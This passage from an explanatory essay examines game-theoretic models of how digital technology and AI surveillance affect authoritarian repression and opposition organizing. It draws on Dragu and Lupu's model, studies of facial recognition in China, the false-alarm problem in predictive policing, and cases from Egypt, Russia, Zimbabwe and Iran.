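The claims about coordination are harder still to test with historical cases. If one army shoots and another refuses under similar laws, differing expectations can explain the result, but they could also explain the reverse. A proper test needs evidence of what officials expected before they acted. A laboratory experiment could help by keeping the penalties fixed and changing only what participants learn about each other's intentions. It would show whether people coordinate in the way the models assume, though not whether soldiers do so when their careers and lives are at risk.

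## Digital technology, surveillance and AI

Activists can use phones to arrange a march, but the police can use those phones to find them. Writers have argued for decades over which effect matters more in a dictatorship, and studies of the internet and social media have not settled it. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) include both effects in one game about preventive repression. Technology makes it easier for opponents to organize, which they call the **mobilization effect**, and easier for the government to carry out surveillance and censorship, which they call the **preventive control effect**.

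### Cheaper tools for both sides

In the model, an authoritarian government chooses its level of preventive repression, *r*, while an opposition group chooses its organizing effort, *p*. *S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the group before it can mobilize. If the government fails, the group brings it down with probability *G*(*p*), so the overall probability that the government falls is (1 − *S*(*r*)) × *G*(*p*). Each side values winning at 1 and loses utility from its own effort. Better technology, *t*, reduces that loss for both sides at any given level of effort.

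More organizing makes the government repress more, and more repression discourages organizing, as in the deterrence version of the small game in the first section. Dragu and Lupu prove that better technology always increases repression. If repression fell instead, opponents would organize more, because they would face less repression and the technology would make organizing easier. The government would then repress more, because it would face more organizing and the technology would make repression easier too. This contradicts the assumption that repression fell. The same reasoning works if the technology helps only one side, even if that side is the opposition.

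As technology improves, opponents may put in more effort because organizing is easier, or less because they expect more repression. The risk that the government falls can therefore rise or fall.

In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*. Repression costs the government *r*²/2*t*, and organizing costs the opponents *p*²/2*t*. In equilibrium

*r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²), *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), and the chance of downfall is *t*/(1 + *t*²)².

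The ruler's payoff in the table is 1 minus the chance of downfall and the cost of repression.

| Technology | Repression | Organizing | Chance of downfall | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32.0% | 0.640 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32.5% | 0.621 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 30.7% | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.0% | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8.0% | 0.760 |

The ruler's risk of downfall peaks when *t* is about 0.58, but opponents' organizing effort peaks when *t* is 1. As *t* rises from 0.58 to 1, opponents try harder while the ruler becomes safer. Dragu and Lupu write that opponents reduce their effort once *t* passes 0.58, but by their own formula this happens only beyond 1. The slip does not affect their general results.

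The amount of organizing is a poor guide to the ruler's safety. It is the same in the first and last rows, although the risk of downfall is four times as high in the first. The success rate of movements that escape prevention can also mislead. As *t* rises from 0.5 to 1, that rate rises from 40% to 50%, while the overall risk to the government falls from 32% to 25%. A researcher who studied only the movements that escaped prevention would conclude that the technology had helped the opposition.

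Dragu and Lupu's general proof covers only the rise in repression and in the chance that the government stops its opponents early. The pattern in which technology eventually makes the ruler safer comes from the cost functions they chose for their example, so they have not proved that it must hold for every ruler. Readers also cannot place a real country in the example's table, because *t* has no units.

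### Which technologies a ruler would block

A ruler who starts at *t* = 0.5 would refuse a technology that raised *t* to 1, because the payoff would drop from 0.640 to 0.625. The same ruler would welcome one that raised *t* to 2. In general, the ruler gains from any technology that leads opponents to organize less. If they organize more, the ruler gains only if the savings on repression outweigh the greater threat.

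Some tools mainly help one side. Dragu and Lupu suggest that WhatsApp may make organizing easier while adding little to the control governments already have over phone and internet networks. Facial recognition helps governments monitor opponents, who probably have little use for it themselves. The next table uses Dragu and Lupu's formulas to compare what happens when *t* doubles from 1 to 2 for the opposition, the government or both.

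| Who gets the better technology | Repression | Organizing | Chance of downfall | Ruler's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.625 |
| Opposition only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.556 |
| Government only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 11% | 0.778 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% | 0.760 |

Dragu and Lupu prove that a ruler always loses from a technology that helps only the opposition and always gains from one that helps only the government. In the second row, the ruler loses despite becoming safer. The government responds to the opponents' new tool with so much repression that its risk of falling drops, but the burden of the extra repression outweighs the benefit of the added safety. This happens in the example once the government already stops at least half of its opponents' attempts. The counterterrorism game has the same structure and threshold. A ban on a messaging app is therefore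 weak evidence that the app would have brought the regime down.

Dragu and Lupu also infer that rulers who can admit some technologies and block others are more likely to stay in power than rulers who cannot. This does not always hold in their example, where a ruler who admits only the government's tool has an 11% chance of falling, compared with 8% for one who admits both the government's tool and its opponents'. The selective ruler is still better off because repression costs less.

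A ruler may also want opponents to speak, since a government that silences everyone cannot tell how unpopular it is. Dragu and Lupu argue that the best technology for such a ruler is centralized and easy to search. Listening to every landline call would cost too much, and state television gives the public no way to complain. China's government lets people criticize some policies online, which helps it gauge support, but censors posts that might lead to collective action.

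Legal limits that make surveillance more expensive should have the opposite effect of a government-only technology, reducing repression and increasing organizing. Dragu and Lupu note that this agrees with research on international human rights law. In the example, moving from the third row back to the first would raise the ruler's risk of losing power from 11% to 25%, which gives the ruler a strong reason to ignore such a law.

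### From digital technology to AI

The 2021 article covers digital communication technology in general, meaning tools for storing, sending and retrieving information. AI appears mainly in the form of facial recognition, an example of a tool that could help only the government. In their March 2022 blog post *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu mention artificial intelligence once, alongside mobile apps, as an example of digital technology. On his homepage, Dragu announces "a new research program on the effects of information and digital technologies" in democracies and autocracies, without mentioning AI. Web searches found no paper, talk or interview by him on AI from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist.

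Applying the model to AI therefore means treating an AI system as a rise in *t* and deciding whose costs it lowers. Software that searches millions of messages probably helps the government more, while a translation or writing tool might help both sides.

The 2022 post illustrates the model with Egypt and China. Dragu and Lupu point out that Hosni Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance when protesters brought it down in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from this and watches the internet closely, and Egypt had seen no comparable movement since. In China, most protests were small, brief and aimed at local officials. Both cases fit the model but don't test it. Egyptians, for example, may have stayed at home because they feared being shot, in which case reactive repression deterred them rather than surveillance.

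Dragu and Lupu also suggest that better prevention, as well as stronger norms and laws, may help explain the worldwide decline in torture and killings that human rights researchers have found. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a measure of prevention as good as the existing measures of violence.

Governments can use the same tool for both kinds of repression. Russian authorities first used AI-powered technology to detain people who had joined demonstrations, according to the introduction to a Human Rights Foundation interview with the political scientist Steven Feldstein. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they began using it to intercept people on their way to protest.

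### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from a study of facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 from a database of news reports and matched these with government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition firms.

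When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher in one quarter, security agencies' purchases of facial recognition were about 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next. Some other local change might explain both, so Beraja and colleagues also made an estimate using only the unrest that weather helped to predict, much as Ritter and Conrad had done with rain. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

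It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because agencies buy it where they have already had trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that tends to bring unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in previously purchased AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by a quarter. An equivalent increase in both AI and surveillance cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

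This is good evidence that facial recognition suppresses some unrest, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is significant at the 5% level in two of its four versions and only at the 10% level in the other two. The amount of AI a prefecture owns, unlike the weather, is not close to random, and prefectures that bought more may have tightened control in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues found that neither police hiring nor local leaders' career incentives explained the result. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

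Both findings fit the 2021 model, in which governments repress more when they expect more organizing, and better tools help them prevent it. The findings do not test its most surprising prediction, that repression rises even if a technology helps only the opposition. A test would need data on surveillance and censorship before and after the arrival of a tool that the police could not use.

Beraja and colleagues also found that firms that won security contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression was improving the technology, an effect that Dragu and Lupu's 2021 model leaves out because it treats *t* as given. With this feedback, a ruler at *t* = 0.5 might accept a small advance that is harmful at first because it leads to larger ones later.

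Exports spread these tools to governments that could not develop them. In April 2018, the Chinese firm CloudWalk reportedly agreed to supply Zimbabwe's security services with facial recognition (Feldstein 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*). Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that AI may do more for governments that are becoming authoritarian than for established autocracies, because the former can buy components of a system that took China decades to build. This is plausible, but China's system also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, which vendors cannot supply.

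### Does AI replace loyal agents?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019), Feldstein claimed that AI gives autocrats three advantages. It makes surveillance cheaper, it is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime, and it helps with "principal-agent loyalty problems", meaning moral hazard in the security forces. Dragu and Lupu's 2021 model includes the first advantage but has no agents who make choices. They mention agents' pay and disloyalty only as part of the cost of repression. The third advantage is more directly relevant to Dragu and Przeworski's model of security agencies.

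Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence that a ruler with AI may need fewer people. They found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI. But a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, and someone who interprets the software's output can still hide a plot or invent one.

Software could even make the loyalty problem worse, as a change to the security chief example in the previous section shows. Suppose that *politics* is the chief's only scheme, and that new software raises the regime's chance of survival from 50% to 80% if the chief neglects prevention. The chance is still 90% if the chief works. The chief now loses so little by neglecting prevention that no bonus the ruler can afford would change that choice. The ruler therefore offers nothing, and the chief takes 32 of the rents. The ruler expects 0.8 × 68 = 54.4, slightly more than the 54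 expected before, but the regime's chance of survival has dropped from 90% to 80%.

Software that completely replaced the chief's work would avoid this problem, so Feldstein's claim depends on how much of that work still needs a person. Facial recognition at a metro gate may need very little human work, but judging whether a private meeting is a conspiracy probably needs much more.

### False alarms

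Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a ruler who relies on prediction has to choose between flagging many innocent people and missing real opponents. Requiring more evidence before the software labels somebody a threat reduces the first error but increases the second. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is equally accurate for threats and innocent people, it flags nearly all of the ten and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

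They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because at 99.99% accuracy the system would flag only about 100 innocent people. A second 99% accurate check would have the same effect if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, though in practice the same unusual habits may well cause errors in both. The harm also depends on what the police do with the results. A list of 10,000 names would be disastrous if they arrested everyone on it, but quite useful if they only used it to decide whom to watch more closely.

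Anastasopoulos and Lian's stronger argument is that people adapt. Citizens invent coded language, leave their phones at home or wear masks, so software trained on past behaviour gets worse at recognizing current behaviour. Officials also distort the system. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The technology made this loyalty problem easier to create, since a local official could restrict people's movements by changing a colour on their phones.

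In the 2021 model, wrongful punishment does not turn people into opponents of the government. Repression only reduces the chance that organizing succeeds. If false alarms make people angry enough, the backlash version of the small game is a better guide, and in that version cheaper surveillance left the government worse off. Anastasopoulos and Lian see such a backlash in the White Paper protests of November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper against covid controls. The government lifted many of the controls on 7 December. The protests came only eight months after Dragu and Lupu had described Chinese protests as small and local, and they show that a heavily monitored population can still mobilize. They are weaker evidence of a backlash against classification errors, because people were also angry about the lockdowns themselves.

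Incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened, according to the China Dissent Monitor figures that Carrozza and colleagues cite. This does not refute Dragu and Lupu, who predicted that organized mass opposition would become less likely *all else equal*. Many of the protests concern unpaid wages or seized land, grievances may have grown, and there might have been even more protests without surveillance. But if these explanations can reconcile rising protest with the model, the absence of a mass movement in Egypt should not count as strong evidence for it either.

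After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women continued to defy the code, and that millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The 2021 model does not cover this kind of reactive repression, which still depended on armed men obeying orders.
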